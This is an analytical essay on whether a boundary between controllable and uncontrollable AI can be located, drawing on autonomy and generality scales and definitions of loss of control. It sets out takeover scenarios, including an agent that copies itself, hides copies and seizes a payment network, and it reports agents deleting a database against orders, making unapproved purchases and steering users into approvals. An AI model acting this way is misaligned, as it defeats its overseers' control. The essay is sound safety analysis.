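# The boundary between safe and risky AI autonomy and generality, and whether it can be found in advance

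## Autonomy, generality and human control

In AI safety, the control boundary is the supposed limit between AI systems that people can reliably correct, restrict or stop and systems that could prevent people from doing so. Writers on the subject often look for it along two scales, autonomy and generality. Autonomy is how far a system selects and carries out actions without human approval. Generality is the range of tasks and settings in which the system is competent. Many writers expect that a loss of control becomes possible somewhere among systems that are high on both scales. They disagree about where the boundary lies, how sharp it is, and whether anyone could locate it before a developer crosses it.

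Karl von Wendt (2022), in *Where are the red lines for AI?*, an essay on the web forum LessWrong, thought it likely that within 20 years developers would be able to build an AI that threatens humanity's survival before anyone knew how to control it. He argued that the only defence would then be for everybody not to build it, so people would need to know which systems are too dangerous to build. He therefore asked where the line lies between the harmless systems of 2022, such as the text generator GPT-3 or the game-playing program MuZero, and a later system that could destroy the world. He also asked what a global law against "dangerous AI" would forbid.

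Von Wendt expected the boundary between safe and risky AI to consist more of grey areas than exact criteria. He thought these areas worth mapping, partly because a usable description would shift the burden of proof onto anyone planning to build a system that fits it. He rejected the popular view that AI becomes dangerous when it reaches human level. AI systems are far better than people at some tasks and far worse at others, so a system that matched people at everything would already be vastly ahead in memory, speed and access to data. A system that was superhuman only at strategy and persuasion might manipulate people into a nuclear war even if it could not recognise a photograph. On this reasoning, the boundary must lie somewhere below human-level competence in most domains. Von Wendt listed properties that might help to locate it, including breadth of capability, opacity, knowledge of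 the world and computing power, but left open how they interact and whether any of them has a threshold.

### Models, agents and tests

The AI models discussed here are neural networks, mathematical structures with billions or trillions of adjustable numbers called weights. A training program sets the weights by feeding the network examples, scoring its output, adjusting the weights slightly to raise the score, and repeating this a huge number of times. Training compute is the amount of arithmetic this takes. In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) puts it at about 10^25 to 10^26 operations for models such as the GPT and Claude series of that time. He estimates that if every person on Earth did one calculation every five seconds without a break, they would need around a billion years to do the same. Developers choose the examples and how the output is scored, but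 not the resulting weights, and they cannot tell from the weights what the model will do.

A model on its own turns an input into an output. An AI agent is a larger software system that includes one or more models and acts in an environment such as a web browser or a computer's file system. Engineers call the software through which an agent acts "tools" and the code that connects the agent's parts "scaffolding".

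Alignment is the question of whether an AI system will do what people want. Aguirre points out that the word "people" is ambiguous. An obedient system follows its user, while a sovereign one follows its own goals and constraints but acts broadly for the good of humanity. Many designs fall between the two. He also distinguishes reliable good behaviour from a real commitment to human preferences, and regards the commitment as far harder to produce and to verify from outside.

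Whether people can control an AI system is a separate question from whether it is well aligned. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, trace the phrase "meaningful human control" to the debate over autonomous weapons, where the campaign group Article 36 introduced it in 2013. The phrase still has no universally accepted definition. Liu and Xu interpret it as requiring that people not only have the right to operate a system, but also understand how it reaches its decisions, have a working means of intervening when it drifts from its goals, and remain answerable for the outcome. By this standard, an off-switch gives little control if nobody would know when to use it.

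A capability evaluation tests what a model or agent can do, normally by scoring it on a fixed set of tasks. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) cites the examples of OSWorld, with 369 tasks in ordinary web and desktop applications, and TheAgentCompany, with 175 tasks like those that employees of a software company do. Capability here means how well a system performs a given kind of task, regardless of what people allow it to do in practice.

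### Autonomy as permission and as ability

The word "autonomy" covers both the freedom that people grant a system and the system's ability to use that freedom. Feng and colleagues use the first sense, defining autonomy as how far a developer has designed an agent to operate without its user's involvement. Developers can set this independently of capability. An agent that excels on every benchmark has low autonomy if it must consult its user before each action, while a mediocre agent can run unsupervised on simple, well-scoped work. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, lean towards the second sense, describing autonomy as the capacity to act without external direction or control.

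Feng and colleagues also distinguish autonomy from what they call agency, the capacity to form an intention and carry it out, which in practice depends heavily on the agent's tools. An agent that can only call a calculator but runs all day unsupervised has high autonomy and low agency. An agent that has a browser and a code editor but asks the user before acting has more agency and less autonomy.

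Graded scales of automation predate those for AI agents. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for remotely operating undersea equipment, and cites the levels of driving automation in the standard SAE J3016 as proof that such a scale can serve as a basis for regulation. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria and benchmarks, sorts the newer scales for AI agents by what they grade: the agent's task performance, the agent's role, or the user's role. Feng and colleagues grade the user's role in five levels.

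| Level | User's role | Who plans and acts | What the user can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | Operator | The user plans and drives the work; the agent helps on request, or makes suggestions and waits | Direct everything |
| L2 | Collaborator | User and agent both plan, delegate and carry out tasks | Edit the plan, or take over the agent's work at any time |
| L3 | Consultant | The agent plans and acts over long stretches, and asks for expertise and preferences | Pause the agent and request changes, though perhaps not take over |
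| L4 | Approver | The agent works alone until it hits a failure, a missing password or a consequential action | Approve or reject; choose beforehand which actions need approval |
| L5 | Observer | The agent plans, acts and works around obstacles alone | Read the activity logs; use an emergency off-switch |

To show that the levels do not depend on the model, Feng and colleagues describe one hypothetical agent at all five levels, with the same model, tools and request, which is to explain the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022. At L1, the user searches the web while the agent suggests queries and summarises reports. At L2, the two divide the work, and the user might do the data analysis. At L3, the agent drafts a research plan, submits it for comment and occasionally asks which literature to examine more closely. At L4, it shows the user the plan for information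 only, and interrupts to request a login or confirm the report's format. At L5, the user makes the request and then receives a finished report with code and figures.

The levels describe how an agent is designed to be used, and actual use can drift from that design. Feng and colleagues worry that users at L4 may stop reading what they approve, and that a misaligned agent could exploit this by gradually getting a disengaged user to approve riskier actions. If the user approves every request by reflex, an agent designed for L4 in effect operates at something close to L5.

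The difference between what an agent is permitted to do and what it is able to do also matters in safety policies. Several AI companies set risk thresholds by asking whether a model can complete some worrying task on its own, such as earning its own revenue. Suppose that an L5 agent completes the task and an L4 agent fails only because it needed a user to click "approve" once. The policy would class the L5 agent as more dangerous, but Feng and colleagues observe that the risks are about the same.

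Their own proposal for measuring autonomy only partly avoids this difficulty. In their "assisted evaluation", the agent first attempts a set of tasks without help. If it misses the pass mark, a standby user gives approvals, then advice, and becomes more involved each round until the agent passes. The least involvement the agent needs to pass determines its level. But an agent might need help because its developer built it to wait for permission, or because it cannot do the work alone, and the result looks much the same in either case. The difference matters a lot for finding a control boundary, because a developer can lift a restriction by changing a setting, while overcoming incompetence generally takes more training or better engineering.

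Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's autonomy scale, adapted from the one for self-driving cars, is useful for placing particular systems. It starts at A.0, where a system acts only as its principal, the person or group it acts for, dictates. At A.2 the principal must stay engaged and ready to take over at any time. At A.3 the system does most tasks alone but relies on the principal for critical decisions, and at A.4 it does everything alone in certain circumstances. At A.5, the top level, it can perform all tasks without oversight or control. Because A.5 entails the loss of the principal's control, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel do not consider it a desirable goal unless the system is well contained, robustly aligned and limited in its capabilities. The definition of A.5 again mixes ability with permission, since a system that can work without oversight may still be subject to it.

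### Generality and capability

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel grade generality in a similar way. A G.1 system masters one task and cannot transfer its skill even to closely related ones. A G.2 system covers a family of related tasks, such as board games, and a G.3 system covers several domains that require different cognitive abilities. A G.4 system succeeds in most human cognitive domains, and a G.5 system succeeds in all of them.

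A scale like this depends on an unstated choice about how well a system must do a task before the task counts. Almost any chatbot is general if the bar is low, and no person is if the bar is the performance of the best human specialist in each field. The phrase "general intelligence" combines how many kinds of task a system can do with how well it does them, although these are different quantities.

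In *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*, Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021) measure an agent's capability and generality separately. They order a collection of tasks by difficulty, which they derive either from the tasks themselves (for instance, how many items one must hold in memory) or from how many other agents solve them. They then plot the share of tasks the agent solves at each difficulty, which normally falls as difficulty rises. Capability is the area under this curve, and generality depends on the curve's shape. An agent is fully general if it solves every task up to some difficulty and none beyond it, so that the curve is a single step. Generality is lower when the agent's failures extend further into the easy tasks and its successes further into the hard ones.

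Two agents can have the same capability but different generality. Suppose task difficulty runs from 0 to 10. A "step" agent solves every task up to difficulty 5 and none above it, while a "scattered" agent solves half the tasks at every difficulty. Capability, C, is the area under the curve of success rate against difficulty, which is 5 for both agents. Generality is 1/√(2M − C²), where M is the same area with each success weighted by its difficulty. For the step agent, M is 12.5, so the square root is 0 and generality is infinite. For the scattered agent, M is 25, so the square root is 5 and generality is 0.2.

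Capability and generality can be only weakly correlated in real data. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues compared 48 people and 12 computer programs on puzzles in which the solver predicts or fills in letters in a sequence. Two programs that worked by arithmetic progression scored very well on capability but were less general than most of the people. They solved some hard sequences that fit their method but failed on simple ones that did not. The correlation between capability and generality was 0.36 among the 48 people in this test and 0.03 among 496 people solving mazes. It reached 0.92 in a comparison of humans, macaques and neural networks at recognising objects, though Hernández-Orallo and colleagues caution that the narrow range of difficulties in that test might explain the high figure.

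Under Hernández-Orallo and colleagues' definition, a fully general agent that can do a task can also do every easier one, so anyone with a good notion of difficulty can predict what it can and cannot do. Aguirre says nearly the opposite. He considers the scope of narrow AI predictable, because a chess program will only play chess, and general-purpose AI unpredictable in its scope, behaviour and results. GPT-4's developers trained it to generate text accurately and got abilities they had neither predicted nor intended. The conflict seems to be mostly one of wording. Aguirre uses "generality" to mean competence across many domains, while Hernández-Orallo and colleagues use it to mean competence that is even up to some difficulty. Language models have so far been broad without being especially even. They answer expert questions but still make occasional elementary mistakes, so testing such a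 model on one task gives weaker evidence about neighbouring tasks than the same test of an evenly competent one.

The measure depends on the choice of difficulty scale. When Hernández-Orallo and colleagues ranked 419 programs that classify iris flowers, switching from one reasonable notion of difficulty to another changed which program ranked as most general and which as most capable. The measure also covers only the tasks in the collection, so a program could in principle be fully general at letter puzzles and useless elsewhere. Applying it to an agent on the open internet would require a difficulty scale for nearly everything one can do there, and no agreed scale appears to exist.

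### Why two axes are not enough

A chart of AI systems by autonomy and generality needs a third dimension for how good each system is at what it does. A household assistant might book appointments, sort the post, translate labels, draft letters and order groceries without supervision, but only as well as a careless beginner. Another system might work unsupervised over the same range of tasks as well as the best human experts. Without the third dimension, the two would sit at the same point on the chart, even though only the expert system could plausibly outmanoeuvre people who were trying to switch it off.

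Aguirre reinterprets AGI, the usual abbreviation for artificial general intelligence, as autonomy, generality and intelligence. By intelligence he means competence at cognitive tasks, which is roughly what other authors call capability. His diagram shows the three as overlapping properties, and he locates both the transformative power of AI and its gravest risk where all three are high. Systems that lack one or more of these properties are already familiar. Some are highly capable but narrow, some are general but need constant human oversight, and some are autonomous but limited in scope. In 2025 he held that only humans combined all three, and that this combination would let digital systems replace people wholesale. He bases a set of proposed legal limits on the diagram.

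Aguirre bases his case for the concentration of danger on how each property makes a system harder to predict. A general system has no fixed scope, so its overseers cannot list in advance what it might do. Autonomous systems tend to be less predictable than passive, obedient ones. When a system is better than its overseers at a task, they often cannot foresee its moves even in principle, because anyone who could reliably predict a top chess program's moves could beat it. Aguirre considers any one of these properties manageable on its own. People live comfortably with chess programs they cannot beat, for example, because those programs only play chess.

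The three properties are not independent. Aguirre notes that general-purpose assistants had taken few actions on their own, partly by design but largely because they were not competent enough to be trusted with complex ones. Even if each step is 97 per cent reliable, a 20-step task succeeds only about half the time. Better models are therefore more able to work alone, which also makes it more attractive to let them. As Feng and colleagues argue, developers can hold autonomy down while capability rises, but they have to keep choosing to do so.

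The claim that danger lies in the overlap also faces objections. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) treat capability and autonomy as conditions for one route to catastrophe, in which an AI system acts on its own. They add conditions that the diagram leaves out: access to external systems, persistence over time, strategic competence and weak safeguards. They deny that any such list is a universal checklist. People can do severe harm with a system that has hardly any autonomy, and more limited systems can be hard to control if enough of them are in use or if they feed into important decisions. Von Wendt's imagined persuader, superhuman at two things and hopeless at much else, is a counterexample to the claim that danger requires generality.

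Aguirre can accept part of this. He claims only that the risks of systems outside the overlap resemble those of other powerful technologies and that people can govern them. The point about misuse does not refute the diagram if the diagram is read as a claim about loss of control, because a person who uses an obedient system as a weapon is in full control of it. The persuader is a harder case for him because it suggests that "high generality" may only have to mean enough breadth to get around human resistance, and nobody has said how much that is.

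### Five systems placed

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel scored several real systems on their scales, including a Waymo self-driving car, the chatbot ChatGPT-3.5 without tools, and Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools. They did not score a robotic lawn mower or AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, but both fit fairly easily on the same scales.

| System | Autonomy | Generality | Capability at its own tasks |
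|---|---|---|---|
| Robotic lawn mower | A.4 | G.1 | Modest |
| Self-driving car (Waymo) | A.4 | G.2 | High, with remote human help in rare cases |
| AlphaFold | A.1 | G.1 | Beyond human experts |
| Chatbot without tools (ChatGPT-3.5) | A.2 | G.3 | Uneven |
| Model with tools (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | A.3 | G.3 | Uneven, but higher |

The mower has about as much freedom as any machine in the table, but it causes little concern because it can only mow. Williams and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, observed that the harm done by the AI of their day was limited to the power people put directly in its control. A mower controls only its blades and its movement around a lawn. A car has much more power over people nearby, and its mistakes are often irreversible, so Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give the Waymo car the highest score of their four systems for efficacy, their term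 for causal impact on the environment. The car is still competent only at driving. AlphaFold far outperforms people at its task but takes no actions. It returns a predicted structure, and a scientist decides what to do with it.

The chatbot and the agent with tools have the same score for generality, but they differ in autonomy, efficacy and the complexity of the goals they can pursue. A chatbot without tools affects the world only through the people who read its answers, whereas an agent with a browser can send requests to other computers itself. Some of the difference in scores arises because the agent, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, is a better model than the chatbot, ChatGPT-3.5. But Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also note that the profile of the same underlying model "may vary hugely" with the environment and tools that people give it. Without the browser, Claude 3.5 Sonnet would move most of the way back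 to the chatbot's scores, even though its weights would be the same.

A position on these scales therefore describes a deployed system, meaning a model together with its tools, permissions and surroundings. Feng and colleagues apply this idea in proposing autonomy certificates, in which an outside body would state the highest level at which a given agent may operate. A new tool or environment would invalidate the certificate, so the developer would have to apply again.

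This is awkward for von Wendt's imagined law, which would forbid building a dangerous AI, not merely connecting one. He deliberately left internet access off his list of dangerous properties. He argued that a system that would be dangerous with access is dangerous without it, because somebody could provide access, by accident or on purpose, without altering the system. People call dynamite dangerous even with no lit match nearby. A reader of von Wendt's essay objected that dynamite is explosive from the day it is made, while a learning system becomes capable of large-scale harm through long interaction with the outside world, so the connections help to create the danger. That seems right for systems that go on learning after release, and it is a reason to care about what developers connect a model to during training. For a model whose training is over, von Wendt's argument is stronger. The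 relevant position is then the furthest one to which somebody could move the model by giving it tools and permissions, which may be well beyond its present position.

By late 2026, companies commonly deploy their strongest general-purpose models as agents with tools, and they have given these agents more autonomy as the number of releases has grown. METR, which tests AI models, reported in May 2026 that its tasks no longer reliably measure models that can do work that takes a skilled person more than about 16 hours. People still disagree about whether any current system is competent enough, across enough domains, to fall inside Aguirre's overlap.

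## What kind of line could separate controllable from uncontrollable AI

To tell whether current systems have crossed the control boundary, we need a definition of uncontrollable AI. Von Wendt proposed in 2022 that people discuss "uncontrollable AI" instead of AGI or superintelligence. He called an AI uncontrollable if it can circumvent or counter nearly all human measures to correct its decisions or restrict its influence on the world. He described a contest, the "game of dominance", in which an AI plans to bring about some state of the world and people who don't want that state try to stop the AI, for example by switching it off. The AI wins if it brings about that state anyway.

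To win, an AI needs only enough skill to beat the opponents it faces. It has to model the world, make a plan, act through machines or people, check the results and adjust. Von Wendt also stresses strategic awareness, Joseph Carlsmith's term for an AI's recognition that it is part of its own plan and so cannot carry the plan out if someone switches it off. Skill at manipulating people could be very useful, while other human abilities, such as moving around in three-dimensional space, may matter much less.

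Von Wendt compares this with companies that lobby against environmental rules or move their factories to countries with laxer ones. But his definition leaves open whose measures have to fail, and how many count as "nearly all". A company that defeats one regulator may lose to another, and a government might be able to stop an AI that a start-up couldn't, by cutting off the electricity.

Official definitions of loss of control also leave room for disagreement. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) quotes two prominent definitions. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI refers to people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The International AI Safety Report's definition applies only when AI systems operate outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining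 control". In 2025, a coding agent wiped a company's production database after being explicitly told not to change anything. The incident arguably meets the European definition, because nobody could reliably direct the agent, but it clearly doesn't meet the other, because people easily regained control.

### Degrees of loss of control

*Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness*, an Apollo Research report by Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), deals with such cases by grading losses of control instead of choosing one definition. It grades them by severity, which is how many people an event affects and how badly, and by persistence, which is how hard it is to interrupt the harm. A "deviation" causes limited harm and is easy to contain. A "bounded" loss of control causes great damage and is difficult, but possible, to contain. A "strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as an event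 can be, with human extinction as the main example.

Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works to see what writers usually mean by "loss of control." They found 40 scenarios that fit at least one of four official definitions, but only 12 were concrete enough for them to estimate the economic damage. They set the lower limit for loss of control at about $1.4 billion in damage, the inflation-adjusted threshold at which a United States government assessment had counted a cyberattack on data as a national-level event. Eight of the 12 scenarios were bounded, four were strict, and none was a deviation. They infer that the term is best reserved for events larger than anything AI had yet caused.

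Stix and colleagues used the same dollar estimate for both axes of their graph because the scenarios contained little information about persistence, so the graph in effect ranks events by economic damage alone. A trading program that lost $2 billion in a minute would count as a bounded loss of control even if it then stopped at the first command. Stix and colleagues acknowledge that economic damage is an imperfect proxy and that none of their boundaries is exact.

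The taxonomy by Stix and colleagues also differs from von Wendt's definition in that it grades events, while he defines a property of an AI system. An AI could be able to defeat every attempt to stop it, and so be uncontrollable in his sense, without having done any harm.

### Four events that people call a crossing

People who say AI has "crossed the line" could mean any of at least four events, which may be months or years apart. Suppose a hosting company uses an AI agent to maintain its servers, and the following happens.

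| Event | In the example | What people could notice |
|---|---|---|
| Gaining the ability to escape control | In March, a new version of the agent becomes able to copy itself to outside servers, pay for them, and replace copies that people delete | Nothing, unless a test brings the ability out |
| Using the ability | In June, the agent starts doing this | Odd payments and network traffic, if anyone looks |
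| Passing the point of no return | In August, there are so many hidden copies that no available effort could remove them all | Perhaps nothing new |
| Causing visible harm | In November, the copies take over computers that run a payment network, and it fails | The failure |

The term "point of no return" comes from Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster of AI progress. He argued in 2020 that the date to worry about is the day when people trying to reduce the risk lose the ability to reduce it much, rather than the day an AI takes over. In the example, that day is in August, three months before the public hears of any problem.

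The events could happen in a different order. The agent might have deleted a customer's files by mistake in February and stopped when told to, which would be visible harm without any escape. The point of no return could also come before the agent uses its ability. If the company had published the agent's weights in April, anyone could have kept a copy and removed its restrictions. Toh and Jain (2026) point out in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* that a developer cannot monitor, patch or withdraw copies that other people have downloaded. April would then have been the point of no return only if nobody could still have stopped those people.

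Stix and colleagues make a similar division. A "state of vulnerability" begins once an AI has, or could get for itself, enough capability, resources and permissions to cause a loss of control. A catalyst then triggers the loss, either because the AI's goals differ from what people intended or because of an ordinary malfunction. Until the damage occurs, the loss is "suspended", and people may not know whether they are in this condition or what is preventing the damage.

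Stix and colleagues expect most paths from a state of vulnerability to end in a loss of control, because nobody can guarantee that an AI will never malfunction. Their conclusion follows only if the risk doesn't shrink fast enough. A constant risk of 1 per cent a year adds up to about 63 per cent over a century, but a risk that starts at 1 per cent and halves every year never adds up to more than 2 per cent. People may therefore be able to survive living with a dangerous ability, but only if safeguards reduce the risk faster than new systems and new uses add to it.

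The web essay *Smokey, This Is Not 'Nam, or: Already over the Red Line* (2026) distinguishes between having an ability and using it, which people often confuse. It claims that AI has already passed the red line for self-replication, and that the only open question is whether models will do it. Part of the evidence is a statement that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had saturated most of the automated tests meant to rule out a high level of autonomy, here in the sense of ability. But when a test can no longer rule out an ability, that doesn't show that the model has it. The statement supports the weaker but still worrying conclusion that we can't say AI has yet to reach the line, not the essay's claim that AI has already passed it.

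### Sharp lines, grey bands and lines set by rule

Suppose researchers could rank AI systems by how hard they are to control, and knew the probability that a competent team could shut each one down within a day. If the probability stayed near 99 per cent up to some system and dropped to near zero at the next, the control boundary would be a sharp line. If it fell slowly over a hundred systems, there would be a grey band of systems that were neither clearly controllable nor clearly uncontrollable. A sharp line requires some mechanism that makes a small change have a large effect, and the usual candidate is self-sustaining growth in an AI's abilities. Without such a mechanism, a grey band seems more likely.

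A third kind of line is one that people choose, and it can be exact even though the underlying change is gradual. Many countries set the age of majority at eighteen, for example, although no biological event happens on that birthday. Such a line is badly chosen if it lies beyond the dangerous region or is based on a quantity that has little to do with the danger.

Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, describes a gradual loss of control, in which a system's autonomy rises with its capability and human control falls. He calls capability and control a "conjugate pair", the physicists' term for quantities such as position and momentum, where knowing one more precisely means knowing the other less precisely. The analogy is loose, because physicists can calculate that trade-off, but nobody has measured the one between capability and control.

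He illustrates the decline with a passenger who tells a self-driving car to stop. Under "explicit" control, the car stops at once, even in the middle of a motorway. Under "implicit" control, it waits for a safe place, such as the hard shoulder. Under "aligned" control, it guesses that the passenger wants a toilet and drives to the next rest stop. Under "delegated" control, the car doesn't wait for an order and stops at a gym because it calculates that the passenger would benefit from a workout.

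It is hard to say where in this series the passenger loses control. Most people would probably rather the car stopped on the hard shoulder than in the middle of the motorway, and would object to being driven to the gym. The series also combines the question of who decides what the car does with the question of who can overrule it. A car that chose its own destinations would have a high degree of autonomy, in the sense of freedom granted to it, but it might still have a brake pedal that always let the passenger stop it. So Yampolskiy's falling curve may describe how much people delegate without showing that they have lost the power to take it back. He ends by calling for researchers to establish "clear boundaries" between controllable and uncontrollable systems, which his curves alone cannot provide.

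The SAFE AI Foundation USA proposed such a boundary, the SAFE AI Operating Point, in a technical report of August 2026. Toh and Jain, who work at the foundation, describe it as an upper bound on capability and autonomy beyond which people cannot retain effective control. They say developers should neither build nor deploy any system above it, whoever the users might be. The bound is meant to take account of capability, behaviour, society, governance and ethics.

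Toh and Jain write the limit as C ≤ C_max, where C is a system's capability and C_max is the highest capability allowed. This formula leaves out autonomy, which their description in words includes. Two systems with the same capability would pass or fail together, even if one waited for approval before every step and the other ran unsupervised for weeks. Autonomy enters the formulas only through a separate limit on how widely people may have access to a system. Toh and Jain also give no value for C_max, and they describe the curves in their diagram as illustrative, not measured. For now, the operating point gives the control boundary a name and a rule for what to do about it, but not a location.

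Another of their formulas shows how a regulator could set a line rather than discover one. The regulator chooses a maximum tolerable risk, R_max, and allows as much access to a system as possible while keeping the expected risk below that figure. Expected risk depends on the system's capability, autonomy and field of use, and on the strength of the controls around it. Because the line depends partly on how much danger people will accept, halving R_max would move it even if no AI had changed. Improving the controls would also move it.

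Other rules are openly stipulated in this way. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, has proposed tiers of regulation based on how many of Aguirre's three properties a system is strong in. AI companies set their own capability thresholds. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) reports that these differ substantially between companies, which makes it difficult for outsiders to verify that a model has crossed one. The thresholds would differ in roughly this way whether the companies were picking points within a grey band or there were a sharp line and nobody knew where it was, so the disagreement doesn't settle which kind of line there is.

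### The argument that a boundary exists

Whatever its shape, there is a simple argument that there must be a boundary somewhere:

1. Some present or past AI systems are controllable.
2. Some possible AI system would not be.
3. Development leads from systems of the one kind to systems of the other.
4. Development therefore crosses a boundary somewhere.

It is hard to deny that some AI systems are controllable. Even Yampolskiy, one of the most pessimistic writers on the subject, grants that a fixed program for playing noughts and crosses is "in every sense fully controllable", because people can verify its source code. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) holds that even a future self-driving car that outperforms every human driver would pose a negligible risk of loss of control, because its generality is low.

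It is less clear whether general-purpose agents are controllable. Stix and colleagues describe a case in which a user asked OpenAI's agent Operator to find the cheapest option for a purchase, and it bought the item without asking for consent. If control means that an AI always does what its user intends, such agents were never controllable, but by that standard hardly anything is. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) observes that nobody is immune to losing control to some extent, and distinguishes being in control in general from being in control of a particular goal. It also says that control requires a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, with enough capacity for the job. If the goal is that the AI stops when its user tells it to, Operator's user probably had control throughout, including during the purchase.

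The claim that some possible system would be uncontrollable is more contested, though it needs a weaker argument than people often give for it. Yampolskiy argues that no superintelligence could be controllable. His case includes a short proof that people cannot predict such a system, which extends Aguirre's point about chess programs to decisions of every kind. Unpredictability alone doesn't establish uncontrollability, because people can unplug a chess program even if they can't predict its moves. Yampolskiy also draws on impossibility theorems from mathematics and computer science, and puts the burden of proof on those who think control is achievable.

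The existence argument requires only one possible superintelligence that people could not control. An example could be a system that is better than any person or organisation at strategy, hacking and persuasion, already runs on computers its opponents cannot locate, and acts to keep itself running. To reject this example, one would have to argue either that such a system is impossible or that people's remaining advantages, such as physical control of power stations and chip factories, would always outweigh its skills. Neither claim is absurd, but I know of no argument that makes either look likely.

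The prediction that AI development will lead from controllable systems to uncontrollable ones may be wrong. Developers might stop in time, their methods might stop producing more capable systems, or they might keep building systems that stay narrow or dependent on people. Stix and colleagues think it more likely that capabilities will keep rising and that economic and strategic pressure will lead people to give AI systems broader permissions. Even if nobody ever builds an uncontrollable system, there is still a boundary between the controllable and uncontrollable systems that are possible.

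The final step assumes that every system is definitely either controllable or not. If so, a sequence that starts with a controllable system and ends with an uncontrollable one must contain a first system that is not controllable. The same reasoning would prove that there is an exact number of grains at which sand becomes a heap. If "controllable" is vague in the way that "heap" is, the argument shows only that development passes through a range of systems that are neither clearly controllable nor clearly uncontrollable.

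Using probabilities avoids the puzzle about heaps, but someone still has to choose a threshold. If the chance of shutting a system down falls from 99 per cent to 1 per cent during development, it must at some stage fall below 90 per cent, 50 per cent, and every other value in between, though a sudden jump could cross many of these thresholds at once. This argument does not establish which threshold matters, and a society that feared extinction would presumably not choose 50 per cent.

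It also doesn't follow from this argument that there is only one crossing point. One developer might improve a model's persuasion and another its hacking, and their models could become uncontrollable at quite different levels of general competence. The crossing point would then depend on which abilities each developer improved. A model could also cross the boundary more than once during its development. Getting better at understanding instructions, for example, might make it easier to control for a while, before other abilities reversed the effect.

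Autonomy and generality also may not be enough to determine the boundary. A careless assistant and an expert one can have the same levels of both, so if only the expert could evade its operators, no limit based on those two properties alone could separate them. A regulator could set the limit low enough to exclude both, but that would ban the careless assistant even though it couldn't evade its operators.

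### Whether goals or narrow skills matter more

One commenter on *Where are the red lines for AI?* objected that even an AI with human-level ability in most domains might be harmless. It could predict what a skilled human would do next and then do that, continuing to behave like a person without pursuing goals of its own. The commenter added that such an AI might be unstable, perhaps because it noticed that it was not human, but thought there was no good evidence either way.

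The imitator is a good counterexample to the claim that ability alone makes an AI dangerous, but a weaker objection to a boundary defined by control. Von Wendt's definition concerns what an AI can do when people oppose it, and a harmless AI may have that ability without ever using it. Yampolskiy illustrates the difference between safety and control with babies, who are much safer with their parents than without them but do not control them. The imitator may also be less harmless than it seems, since skilled people sometimes resist attempts to stop them, and a faithful imitation would do the same.

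Goals matter in deciding what to do about the boundary. If developers could reliably tell which systems would never resist correction, banning every system able to resist would needlessly give up many benefits. The case for limiting ability is that developers cannot yet tell this reliably, and it would weaken if they learned how.

Another objection is that narrow systems can be catastrophic, so a limit on general ones would miss much of the danger. Von Wendt's superhuman persuader is one example. He also suggested that social media algorithms already do serious damage by promoting extreme views, but the commenter who mentioned the imitator doubted this and thought the growth in communication explained more of the damage.

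This objection relies largely on treating "catastrophic" and "uncontrollable" as the same thing. Wherever the control boundary lies, a regulator who wants to stop people from using an obedient program to design dangerous viruses would need to limit the program's subject matter or who may use it. The persuader remains the harder case, as it was for Aguirre's diagram. If such a system is possible, even an AI with low generality could be uncontrollable if it is good enough at the few skills that decide the contest.

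### Defences, groups of systems and slow erosion

The boundary depends on people's means of control as well as the AI's abilities, so better monitoring, or other AI systems that watch for intrusions, could make a formerly uncontrollable system controllable. Yampolskiy doubts that this can go on for long, because he thinks a controlling system must be at least as intelligent as the one it controls. People would then need another system to control the controller, and so on without end. This requirement seems too strong. A less intelligent system can succeed if it has more information, more computing power or control of the power supply, just as ordinary prison guards can hold clever prisoners. But these advantages are limited and may not be enough against a far more intelligent system.

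The level of capability at which AI becomes uncontrollable can also fall as people come to depend on it. A hospital that could once have switched an AI off for a week may rely on it so heavily after five years that patients would die within an hour of a shutdown. The hospital would then have less control over the AI, even though the AI had not changed. A rule that sets a fixed level of capability will therefore become too strict or too lax unless somebody keeps revising it as defences and dependence on AI change.

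Limiting each AI system separately may not prevent a group of them from doing harm. Suppose one agent can read a company's passwords but cannot send messages outside, while another can send messages but cannot read the passwords. Neither can leak a password alone, but together they can. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) formalizes this point with two conditions, one that limits the harmful authority of each agent and another that no group of agents can combine to do harm. The conditions are logically independent, so meeting one doesn't guarantee meeting the other. Yampolskiy likewise notes that a collection of narrow AIs, each easier to control than a general one, may together act as an AGI.

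A defender of the boundary can reply that each point on the chart should represent a whole group of AI systems. The argument that a boundary exists would then still hold, since some groups are controllable and some possible groups are not. But the boundary would be much less useful to an inspector. Certifying one agent would provide little information about what happens when its owner connects it to a thousand others, and there may be no single developer who knows what all of them can do together.

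The hardest case for the existence argument is one in which people lose control without any contest. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) describes this case, and Barrett and colleagues cite it for the concern that humanity could lose its power very gradually as it grows more dependent on AI. A government that needs its citizens' work and taxes has a reason to listen to them. If AI systems did nearly all the work and produced nearly all the revenue, that reason would weaken, even if each system obeyed its owner. Companies that kept people in charge of important decisions might lose business to faster competitors that didn't, so each step toward dependence on AI could look sensible to the people taking it.

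Barrett and colleagues distinguish active loss of control, in which an AI undermines human control, from passive loss, in which people stop exercising meaningful oversight. Von Wendt's definition fits the active kind. Passive loss might occur even if no AI could defeat a determined attempt to correct it, because nobody makes the attempt. A regulator could therefore test every system and find each one controllable even though society had lost control of where it was going.

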